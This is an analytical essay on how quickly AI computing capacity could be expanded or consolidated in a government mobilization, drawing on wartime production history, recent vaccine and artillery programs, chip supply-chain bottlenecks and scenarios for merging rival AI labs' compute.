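Learning by doing means a company becomes more productive as it gains experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed per plane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. Wartime production records seemed to confirm this and influenced later theories of economic growth.

Ilzetzki points out a problem with this evidence. The military sent more orders to plants that were already productive, so experience and productivity would rise together even if workers learned nothing from experience. In his data, plants with high productivity in early 1944 accumulated more output by May 1945.

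To separate cause from effect, he uses changes in military strategy. When the military needed more bombers, for example, orders rose at most bomber plants for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. He therefore predicts demand for a model at a given plant from the national output of similar aircraft on other production lines. His data cover 61 plants and 83 models.

He finds that 1% more demand raised a plant's total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that were already using their equipment heavily gained about twice as much as other plants. They adopted assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism under control. He calls this "learning by necessity" because managers made costly changes when they had no easier way to meet demand.

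If his result held for large increases in demand, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26%. That would help a mobilization, but a plant would still need almost 60% more labor and capital to double its output. The estimate might be too low for a whole industry, because his method leaves out what plants learned from each other.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) reduces the role of learning further. It uses new investment records to show that the estimated rate of learning depends heavily on whether the calculation includes capital. Shipyards kept adding cranes, welding equipment and workspace while they gained experience, so earlier studies had attributed some of the effect of this investment to learning. Part of the measured gain also reflected lower quality. Hundreds of Liberty ships developed cracks and a few broke in two, though brittle steel and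 design flaws contributed along with hurried work.

Alexander Field makes a broader objection in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023). He estimates that total factor productivity in all US manufacturing fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, almost a fifth in total. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4% a year, after growing about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941.

*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) calculates manufacturing productivity growth by taking the growth in inflation-adjusted output and subtracting the growth in labor and capital, weighted 70% and 30%. It attributes the decline in productivity mainly to the sudden change in products. Companies had to stop making goods they knew well, install new tools and learn to make unfamiliar ones. Shortages then interrupted production and led firms to hoard materials.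 Most of what firms learned was useful only for weapons that they stopped making in 1945.

The hardest part of this calculation is valuing weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24, but it flew farther, carried more bombs and had a pressurized cabin. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices did not rise. If it was worth only one and a half, prices doubled, and productivity was lower than the dollar figures suggest. Bombers had no ordinary market that could have shown their relative value. Field therefore trusts his comparison of 1941 with 1948, both years of mostly civilian production, more than his wartime estimates. The economist Robert Gordon remains skeptical.

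Both economists could be right, because they measure different things. Ilzetzki follows the same aircraft model in the same plant, so his figures leave out the losses from switching products, while Field's include them and cover the rest of manufacturing. Ilzetzki's evidence is more useful for predicting how quickly companies could make more of a product they already make, and Field's is a better guide to what the whole economy would lose in a mobilization. AI chips are already in mass production, so expanding production would need less retraining and retooling than converting car companies to build bombers did. But new generations of chips arrive every year or two, and each requires some of the changes that slowed Willow Run.

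### Covid vaccines and artillery shells

Two recent programs give some idea of whether governments can still raise production this quickly. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, supported the development and manufacture of Covid-19 vaccines. The government paid companies to begin production before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, and used the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill those companies' orders first. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December, seven months after the launch.

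Production was slower than planned but still very fast. The original goal was 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month, and deliveries passed 300 million around the beginning of May. Pfizer developed its vaccine without Warp Speed money but had a large purchase contract. It made about 75 million doses worldwide in 2020 and more than 3 billion in 2021, a 40-fold increase.

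That growth was possible because companies could convert existing drug plants and the quantities of active ingredient were tiny. A billion doses of Pfizer's vaccine contain about 30 kilograms of messenger RNA. Hurried conversion could still fail. At a contractor's plant in Baltimore, contamination ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in early 2021.

Artillery shells are a much less encouraging case. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 155-millimeter shells a month. Output had doubled by late 2023 and was around 40,000 a month in mid-2025. The Army planned to reach 100,000 by October 2025 but had to postpone that goal until 2026. Growth averaged only about 1.4-fold a year, even though the shell's basic design is more than a century old.

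The industry had little spare capacity. The shells came from a few old plants, and the United States had not produced TNT, one of the main explosives, since the 1980s. Companies were reluctant to build factories without long-term orders, because demand had collapsed after earlier wars. A new plant near Dallas opened in May 2024 but fell far behind schedule.

European shell production followed a similar course. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year but delivered only about half of them by the deadline. The German company Rheinmetall built a new shell factory in about 18 months and opened it in August 2025. It planned to make 25,000 shells there that year and expected to reach the full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027. As at Willow Run, building the factory took less time than reaching full production.

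These governments wanted more shells but did not reorganize their economies to get them. The slow increase is therefore better evidence of what money and political support can do in peacetime than of the limits of full mobilization.

### Growth multiples and AI chips

The next table gives the average annual multiple for each case. A multiple of 2 means that output doubled every year.

| Product and period | Main source of growth | Time to volume production | Annual multiple |
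|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft by weight, 1940–1944 | Expanded plants, then new ones | About 2 years | 2.6 |
| US merchant ships by tonnage, 1941–1943 | Mostly new yards, simple design | About 18 months | 4 |
| US synthetic rubber, 1942–1944 | New chemical plants | About 18 months | 6 |
| Pfizer's Covid vaccine, 2020–2021 | Converted drug plants | Less than a year | 40, for one year |
| US artillery shells, 2022–2025 | Old plants, with some new ones | More than 3 years to triple | 1.4 |
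| World AI computing capacity, latest annual rate | Private orders and better chips | Already in volume production | 2.6 |

The highest production multiples come from products that started near zero, so time to volume production is a better guide to how fast an already large industry can grow. Converted plants delivered within months when the work was familiar. New plants took about a year and a half for simple products and two to three years for complex ones.

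AI computing capacity is growing about as fast as American aircraft output did during the war, without a mobilization. The AI figure, 2.6-fold a year, is for all the chips in use, but if that growth continues, the capacity added each year will eventually grow at the same rate. Part of the increase comes from better chips. In money terms, Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to late 2026, while the value of US aircraft output grew 30-fold from 1940 to 1944, or 2.3-fold a year.

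A government could not speed up chip production much by adding shifts, because advanced chip factories already run day and night. The closest equivalent to converting car plants to war production would be switching production lines from phone and laptop chips to AI chips.

A successful conversion could still put the supply of AI computing capacity ahead of its present trend. A 50% increase, about as much as aircraft plants gained by running longer hours, would put supply about five months ahead, and a doubling would put it almost nine months ahead. New factories could add more, but not for at least two years if they took as long as the wartime bomber plants.

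## What limits a rapid increase in chips and data centers

Private companies are already trying to buy more AI chips than the world's factories can make, so a government with a large new budget would face the same shortages. An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer, on which a manufacturer such as TSMC prints the circuits that do the calculations. A packaging plant joins those circuits to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Other factories build the chips into servers, which must be housed in a data center that needs electricity and construction workers.

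The table gives recent figures for each part of this chain. Those for power equipment, the grid and labor are approximate.

| Part of the chain | Output or capacity | Growth | Time to add capacity | What would speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | AI's use has grown 1.8 times a year since 2022 | 2–3 years | Reassignment now, purchase guarantees for later years |
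| Advanced packaging | 120,000–140,000 wafers a month at TSMC in 2026 | 1.9 times a year | 7–9 months for machines, longer with a new building | Money |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | 1.9 times a year in value | About 2 years | Money, mostly by drawing capacity from other memory |
| Servers | Roughly matches chip supply | Same as chips | Months | Neither, without more chips and memory |
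| Large transformers and gas turbines | About 20 gigawatts of turbines a year from the largest American maker | Slow | 2–4 years from order to delivery | Legal priority, at other buyers' expense |
| US generation and grid | About 1,300 gigawatts | 2% a year | 2–5 years | Permits and legal priority |
| Skilled labor | About 800,000 US electricians | 1% a year | 4–5 years of training | Higher wages, at other builders' expense |

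### The wafer shortage that AI 2027 missed

In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean expected packaging and memory to limit growth in AI chip output to 1.65 times a year. He assumed that suppliers would double their capacity annually but lose about a sixth of it because the chips were getting harder to make. Better chip designs would multiply compute by another 1.35 each year, so total compute would grow about 2.2 times a year.

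Dean thought wafer supply was very unlikely to limit growth in chip output before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer production in 2023 (names for successive manufacturing processes, with smaller numbers for newer ones). He calculated that this share would reach no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, he expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip output to around 1.25 times a year.

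His projection of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026 is about what Epoch AI's growth rate implies. But the wafer shortage came earlier than he projected. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI is using just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Dean's 40%, because they leave out the 5-nanometer lines and include the processors and networking chips that surround AI chips. Epoch AI uses a measure closer to his and finds that the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of 3- to 5-nanometer output in 2025. But 3-nanometer capacity was tighter than this average suggests, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving to that process at about the same time, and phone and computer chips already filled much of it.

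TSMC had also been cautious. According to Chiam and colleagues, its investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, about two years into the AI boom. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts the company's planned investment for 2026 at $60–64 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest about twelve times as much.

### New chip plants

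A chip plant takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Manufacturers can't install machines until they have finished the cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses them. TSMC was building nearly 20 plants in October 2026, 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. New 3-nanometer plants should start volume production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028.

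TSMC can move faster at an existing site: the second Tainan plant, which it announced in October, is due in less than two years. A plant that a government ordered today at a new site would probably add no capacity before 2029. A newcomer would need even longer, because TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Even Terafab, the chip project of Tesla and SpaceX, is discussing a partnership with TSMC, which insists on operating any shared plant itself.

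More money would not speed up chip production much. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, twice its planned investment for the year. It says chipmaking machines are in short supply, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in world AI compute will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of limited EUV capacity. It assumes there will be about 700 EUV machines by then. If half of their capacity went to AI, these machines could supply 390–430 gigawatts of compute from 2026 to 2031.

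Dean's slowdown after 2027 therefore still looks plausible, though perhaps too early and too sharp. AI chip output can grow faster than wafer output only while AI is taking wafers from other products, and once AI uses 86% of a process, few wafers are left to take. TSMC plans to expand capacity for its newest processes by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce, which should keep growth above 1.25 times for a while. But those processes start from a small base, and *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year.

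### Packaging and memory

Packaging capacity has grown much faster in response to spending. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its main method of joining logic to memory, was about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. Investors cited by TrendForce (2026) expected 120,000–140,000 in 2026, plus 50,000–60,000 from partner companies. These figures imply that capacity nearly doubles each year, well above the 60% growth that AnandTech says TSMC once planned. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for new machines at seven to nine months or more.

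Wafer counts overstate the growth in finished chips because packages are getting larger. TSMC already makes packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing packages with nine and fourteen times that area.

The supply of memory has been harder to expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. The four largest chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Some of the added HBM spending paid for more memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

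Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. If a government also offered to pay, SK Hynix would have another source of funding but would still have to build the cleanrooms.

Sources differ on which shortage is worst. TSMC said in January 2026 that its wafers were the main limit on AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Chiam and colleagues agreed in March and thought packaging was easing, while Epoch AI pointed to memory in May. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match the wafers it expects to make, so neither has much spare capacity, and a mobilization that relieved one shortage would soon be limited by another.

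Server factories can expand within months, but they depend on the same memory makers. Each main processor in Nvidia's next server racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as before.

### Power, construction and labor

Electricity seems to be a less serious limit than chips, at least for now. TSMC sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centers and was satisfied with what they found. The company has an interest in sounding confident, but it would also suffer if customers stockpiled chips they couldn't power and then cut their orders. Epoch AI finds that developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in less than two years, and that the record for power capacity at one site doubles every ten months.

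Local delays still matter. Late data centers forced Microsoft to lower its 2026 spending. Many American projects wait years for a grid connection. Some developers avoid that wait by generating their own electricity from gas, but they must then wait for turbines. By late 2025, the three main turbine manufacturers had sold most of their output for several years ahead. Large transformers typically took two to three years to arrive.

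The US government's legal powers would help most here. Priority orders could send turbines and transformers to data centers first, though other buyers, such as utilities, would wait longer. Officials could also speed up permits and change the rules for connecting large users. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could serve about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption during the few hours of greatest strain. That is more than the 50 gigawatts Dean expected all AI in the United States to need at the end of 2027, and meeting it would require few new power plants.

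Skilled workers are hard to requisition. More than 6,000 people have worked at once on the data center site in Abilene, Texas. American electricians usually train for four or five years, so higher pay can attract them from housing and office construction but can't quickly produce more of them. TSMC's first Arizona plant opened about a year late, and the company blamed a shortage of workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. A government could send military engineers or issue visas to foreign specialists, which would probably help a chip plant more than extra money would.

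### Moving wafers from phones to AI

The closest equivalent to wartime conversion is moving wafers from phone and computer chips to AI chips, which requires no new construction. Both kinds of chip already use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and Epoch AI estimates that a finished AI chip ships about 16 weeks after the manufacturer makes its logic. A reassigned wafer could therefore become a usable chip in about four months, compared with two to three years for a new plant.

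AI already takes most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, which limits how much diverting the rest could increase AI chip output. If AI had taken all of these wafers in 2026 instead of 60%, output of AI chips on that process would have been two thirds higher (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). At the 86% share that Chiam and colleagues expect for 2027, taking the rest would add only 16%.

Counting chips gives a similar result for 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for smartphones could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, using all of the wafers would add about 14 million H100-equivalents, more than half of the roughly 25 million the world is already on course to add in 2026.

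The effect on the total stock of compute is smaller, because one year's production is only part of that stock. If the same percentages applied to all AI chips, full conversion in 2026 would have put the world's stock about four months ahead of its trend, and full conversion in 2027 would put it only about one month ahead. Companies have already brought about most of the conversion by paying for it. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer production, a step a government might have ordered in wartime.

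Phone makers are now moving to TSMC's 2-nanometer process, whose capacity will more than double in 2027. A government could claim that capacity too, but chips designed for another process would first have to be redesigned, which usually takes a year or more.

A memory shortage would probably stop a large conversion from consumer to AI chips before a wafer shortage did. Chiam and colleagues calculate that cutting shipments of consumer devices by 25% would free memory equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the same wafers would yield only 20–27% more HBM. Supplying enough HBM for two thirds more AI chips would mean cutting consumer shipments by roughly 60–85%, close to the wartime ban on civilian cars.

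Expensive memory is already raising phone prices, and Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%. Memory makers have probably planned for a drop of that size, so it wouldn't free much additional capacity for a national project.

### Why more money can mean higher prices

When chip factories are already running at capacity, extra money mainly changes who gets the chips and what they pay. Economists measure how much output responds to price with the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% price increase raises chip output by about 1%.

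Suppose that private companies buy 100 chips for $1 each. A government then spends another $50 on chips while the companies keep spending $100, so total spending rises to 1.5 times its old level. If output is proportional to the price raised to the power *e*, where *e* is the elasticity of supply, the price rises to 1.5^(1/(1+*e*)) times its old level.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Total chips | Government's chips | Private companies' chips |
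|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, factories full | 45% | 104 | 35 | 69 |
| 0.5, some wafers move from phones | 31% | 114 | 38 | 76 |
| 2, time to build new plants | 14% | 131 | 44 | 87 |

The elasticities are illustrative, but an elasticity near 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the first year. In that case the government gets 35 chips, of which 31 would otherwise have gone to private companies and only 4 are new. The purchase works for the project, but it barely increases the world's compute and raises the price of chips for everyone, including the taxpayers who fund it.

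Memory prices have largely followed the pattern in the first row. On the July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's own gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter. Ordinary memory has become so profitable that producers have little reason to make more HBM unless AI companies pay more than their current contracts specify. Higher bids could move some memory capacity to AI, but most of it would come from phones and computers.

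TSMC rations its wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. According to Morales (2026), CEO C.C. Wei promised shareholders stable prices and warned that TSMC would not be able to meet demand for a long time. He said in July that his customers couldn't survive a price four or five times as high. Smaller increases may still happen, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase as Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin* describes one for packaging. But as long as TSMC keeps prices below what buyers would pay, a government needs higher priority for TSMC's wafers more than it needs a bigger budget.

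The best argument for public money is that it could get suppliers to build more capacity for later years. Wei says that all of his customers try to tell him the truth about their future demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so he plans for less than they ask. In 1940, American aircraft makers also feared being left with surplus factories. A government could take over that risk by promising to buy the output of extra plants in 2029 and 2030, whatever happened to AI demand. The promise might cost little if demand stayed strong, but the extra output would come too late for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028.

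### Factories outside American law

TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, and most of it is in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea. The US president can order American companies to put a national project first, but he has no such power over the plants in Taiwan and South Korea.

The US president has some indirect influence over foreign chipmakers. Apple, Qualcomm and Nvidia are American companies, so an order could in principle make Apple and Qualcomm give up wafers for Nvidia, though TSMC would still have to agree to the exchange. It probably would, since AI chips already get priority over consumer electronics. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection, and their chip industries use American machines and software. Both governments would therefore have strong reasons to grant a request from Washington,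 but negotiating would take time, and either might want something in return.

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona, now $265 billion, would bring more of the chip industry under American law. But the company has given no firm schedule for the additional $100 billion it announced in July, and chips from its first Arizona plant have generally had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

### China's shortage of chips

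China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, builds power plants and transmission lines faster, and can order local governments to provide land. But it can't make enough good chips to turn those advantages into much compute. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of the country, so Chinese manufacturers have to print advanced circuits with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

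Europe 2031 forecasts China's share of world AI compute at about 11% measured by power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. This implies China uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity per unit of compute as other countries. Cheap power can make up for this inefficiency, but not for the small number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

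Memory also limits Chinese chip production. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls cut off these sales. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so those stacks would supply fewer than a million chips, each somewhat slower than an H100. Chinese companies are developing their own HBM but are still behind.

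In a mobilization, the Chinese government could quickly reassign domestic wafers from phones to AI because it has authority over the whole domestic supply chain. But the supply of advanced wafers is small. More money would help China most if it sped up the development of its own chipmaking machines, and that will probably take years.

### A war over Taiwan

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off the project's supply of chips. A Chinese blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production within weeks without destroying any factories, because the island imports nearly all its fuel, keeps only a couple of weeks of natural gas, and relies on foreign suppliers for chemicals, spare parts and repairs.

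If the war stopped 90% of new AI chip production at the beginning of 2027, the world's stock would grow that year from about 40 million H100-equivalents to about 46 million, a rise of 16%. On its recent trend, the stock would reach 104 million, a rise of 160%. Plants in Arizona and South Korea might raise the lower figure, though they would be short of packaging and some materials. Replacing the lost capacity would take years, even with unlimited money.

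The United States would still have far more compute than China, because American companies own most of the chips already in use. But its lead would grow more slowly, and China's domestic factories would supply a much larger share of the world's new chips. The chips Americans already own could still support a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP if one project used nearly all of them.

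## Merging rival AI companies' computing power

Consolidation transfers rivals' existing chips to the leading AI project, so it isn't limited by shortages of wafers, memory and power. A merger could in principle take effect within weeks.

### The consolidation factor

The gain is the project's new compute share divided by its old one. This consolidation factor can also be expressed as time, namely how long the leader would have needed to reach the same amount of compute through ordinary growth:

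**Time saved in years = ln(consolidation factor) ÷ ln(annual growth in the leader's compute)**

In AI 2027, the contingency plan of August 2027 would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, so the transfer would save about nine months (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.4 = 0.75 years). Pooling all US companies' compute, which is 70% of the world's total at that point, would go further than the plan and raise OpenBrain's share by a factor of 3.5.

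Berg and Ho estimate the factor for a US project at four to five. They assume the project would devote the same fraction of its compute to its largest training run as companies do now. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of four to five saves 12 to 14 months.

In AI 2027, China pools its compute in steps. The group led by DeepCent uses almost half of the country's AI compute in mid-2026 and nearly all of it by August 2027. China's share of world compute falls from 12% to 10% over that period, so the group's share rises only from about 6% to 10%, a factor of 1.7. In Dean's forecast, the share of world compute used for Chinese AGI development rises more, from 2% in 2024 to 12% in 2027. Most of that increase comes from moving chips out of other work, such as ordinary cloud services, rather than from merging AGI projects. Even after China pools nearly all its compute in AI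 2027, DeepCent has half as much as OpenBrain. The American contingency plan would widen that ratio from 2:1 to 5:1.

These time savings are based only on growth in chips. Algorithms also improve about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold when physical compute grows fourfold. At that rate, a factor of four to five puts a project seven or eight months ahead, and OpenBrain's factor of 2.5 puts it about five months ahead. The conversion also assumes that people still do most of the research, since extra compute helps more once AI systems do it.

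### Why the gain happens only once

No project can have more than all of the world's compute, so merging can multiply the leader's compute by at most one divided by its current share. The table assumes that without a merger, the leader's compute would grow fourfold a year.

| Leader's share before the merger | Largest possible factor | Most time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 months |
| 20% | 5 | 14 months |
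| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 months |

After the merger, the project's computing power can grow only about as fast as the pool it has absorbed. Dean's growth rate of 3.4 times a year for the leader's compute combines a world stock that grows 2.25 times a year with a leader's share that grows 1.5 times. A merged project with no rivals left to absorb would have only the growth in the world stock. On the same trend, a leader that never merged would still go from 20% to 50% of world compute in a little over two years, so consolidation mostly brings forward a concentration that the market was already producing.

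### Who has the compute in 2026

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals, but real AI companies are much closer together. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers were using in December 2025, with 90% ranges. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, out of about 20 million sold. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and each share would be a third higher.

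| Developer | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of running compute | Dean's projection for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 12% |
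| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 65% |

OpenAI probably had the most computing power, though DeepMind may have had more. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is closing. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If their compute grew as fast as their spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in spring 2027.

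Merging all five companies would multiply OpenAI's compute by 3.5. If DeepMind's compute was at the top of its estimated range, DeepMind would be the leader, and the merger would multiply its compute by 2.8 because it would already have a larger share of the total. The leader gains more from a merger when the companies have similar amounts of compute. If all five were equal, the factor would be five, but a leader that already had most of the compute would gain little.

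Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The share owned by Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. These figures measure ownership rather than use, and can't be added to those in the table because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from the same companies.

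The next table applies the formula to several possible mergers, assuming fourfold annual growth. The last two rows also include a three-month delay between the sale of a chip and its use.

| What comes together | H100-equivalents | Factor | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 1.7 | 5 months |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 3.3 million | 1.9 | 6 months |
| All five developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
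| DeepMind and the rest of Google's chips | 4 million | 2.5 | 8 months |
| Everything the five largest owners have | 11 million | 6.5 | 16 months |

Google could multiply DeepMind's compute by about 2.5, the same factor as OpenBrain, without merging with anyone, by giving DeepMind all of Google's AI compute. About half of that compute goes to Google's cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and some of the rest runs search features and chooses advertisements. Moving it all to DeepMind would mean giving up a very profitable business and cutting off Anthropic, one of Google's largest cloud customers.

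Companies are already consolidating compute by renting it. When Anthropic agreed to take over the Colossus 1 data center from its rival xAI, now part of SpaceX, it gained compute equal to about a quarter of what it was using at the end of 2025, which is worth two months by the formula. 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, reports that either side can cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice, so this kind of consolidation is easy to undo.

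Rights to future chips soon matter more than the chips already in use. Suppose OpenAI had received all the compute its four rivals were using at the end of 2025 but none of their later orders, and its own compute kept growing fourfold a year. It would at first have had 3.5 times as much compute as without the transfer, but only 1.6 times as much a year later and 1.2 times as much after two years. Anthropic has signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity over the coming years, according to 龙's article, and had roughly 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A government that transferred only existing data centers, as in AI 2027, would take the smaller part of the trailing companies' existing and contracted capacity.

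### What a merger would lose

The factor treats all chips as interchangeable, but the companies use different types. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use Nvidia chips, DeepMind uses Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium chips. To move a model from one type to another, engineers have to rewrite and retune much of its low-level software, and mixing types in a single training run is even harder. If a merged project used only the chips of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the factor would fall from 3.5 to 1.9.

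Anthropic's experience suggests that a mixed fleet is manageable if each type of chip gets its own jobs. Some chips also suit particular work better. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6 times. Newer chips are therefore more useful for running models than their H100-equivalents suggest, so a merged project could run models on them and leave more of the training to older chips.

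Distance mainly affects the largest training runs. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents on one campus in Indiana, and xAI had about 550,000 at two sites in Memphis. Each total is less than a tenth of what the five developers used together, and a merger would not reduce the distance between sites. Dean thought the largest run OpenAI could have done in 2024 was about 100,000 H100s for four months, partly because it rented from at least three providers whose data centers were not well enough connected. Developers have since become better at training across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. But linking sites that belong to different cloud companies would take new fiber and a good deal of engineering.

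Most other work doesn't need linked sites. A project can run experiments, generate training data and serve customers wherever it has free chips. Dean expects these uses to take most of the leading company's compute by late 2027, with only 20% going to training runs. A project could therefore use scattered chips to improve its research almost immediately, but would have to wait to train a single enormous model.

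Serving customers also takes compute, and it used about half of OpenAI's in 2025. If all five developers used half their compute this way before and after a merger, the merged project would still have 3.5 times OpenAI's original research compute, because research's share would not change. If the project instead shut down the four rivals' products and put all their chips into research, it would have six times OpenAI's original research compute. But it would lose the rivals' revenue, and many of their customers would switch to OpenAI's products, which would then need more chips.

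The owners' remaining compute is even harder to free up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides these companies' chip use into renting chips out, running their own AI labs, and improving products such as advertising and search. Epoch AI can't tell which use takes the most computing power. A government that claimed all 11 million H100-equivalents would disrupt thousands of businesses that rent computing power and have nothing to do with the race for AGI.

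A government that merged rival AI companies could keep their data centers but might lose their researchers, who can quit. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Employees forced into a rival company might react in the same way. They would have fewer places to go if every leading American developer were part of the project, but they could still start companies, move abroad or work less hard.

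A merger would also leave fewer companies choosing their own research directions. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a product that hundreds of millions of people used. If Google's managers had controlled all American AI research then, they might have taken much longer to see what the design could do.

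A single project can still try several approaches if its leaders want to. The Manhattan Project developed three ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. When its first plutonium bomb design failed in 1944, it already had a team working on another. Pursuing several approaches at once is expensive, and managers under pressure to finish quickly may cut the alternatives. Competing companies try different approaches without anyone having to plan it.

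### What shared knowledge would add

The merged project would have the best methods of all five companies. Nobody outside them knows how much that would help. Researchers change jobs often and good ideas spread within months, so the companies probably share much of this knowledge already. If the rivals' remaining secrets made training 20% more efficient, the project would gain about one month of progress at recent rates.

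The five developers train similar models on similar data, so after a merger one good training run could replace several. The consolidation factor already includes this saving because it counts all the rivals' chips as available to the project. The saving is often listed as another gain, but that counts it twice. Access to the record of the rivals' past experiments, including the failures that companies rarely publish, is a separate gain.

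The best recent test of such a merger came in April 2023, when Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind, two research groups that had been building separate language models. The combined group announced its first joint model, Gemini, less than eight months later. Google released the largest version to the public in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4.

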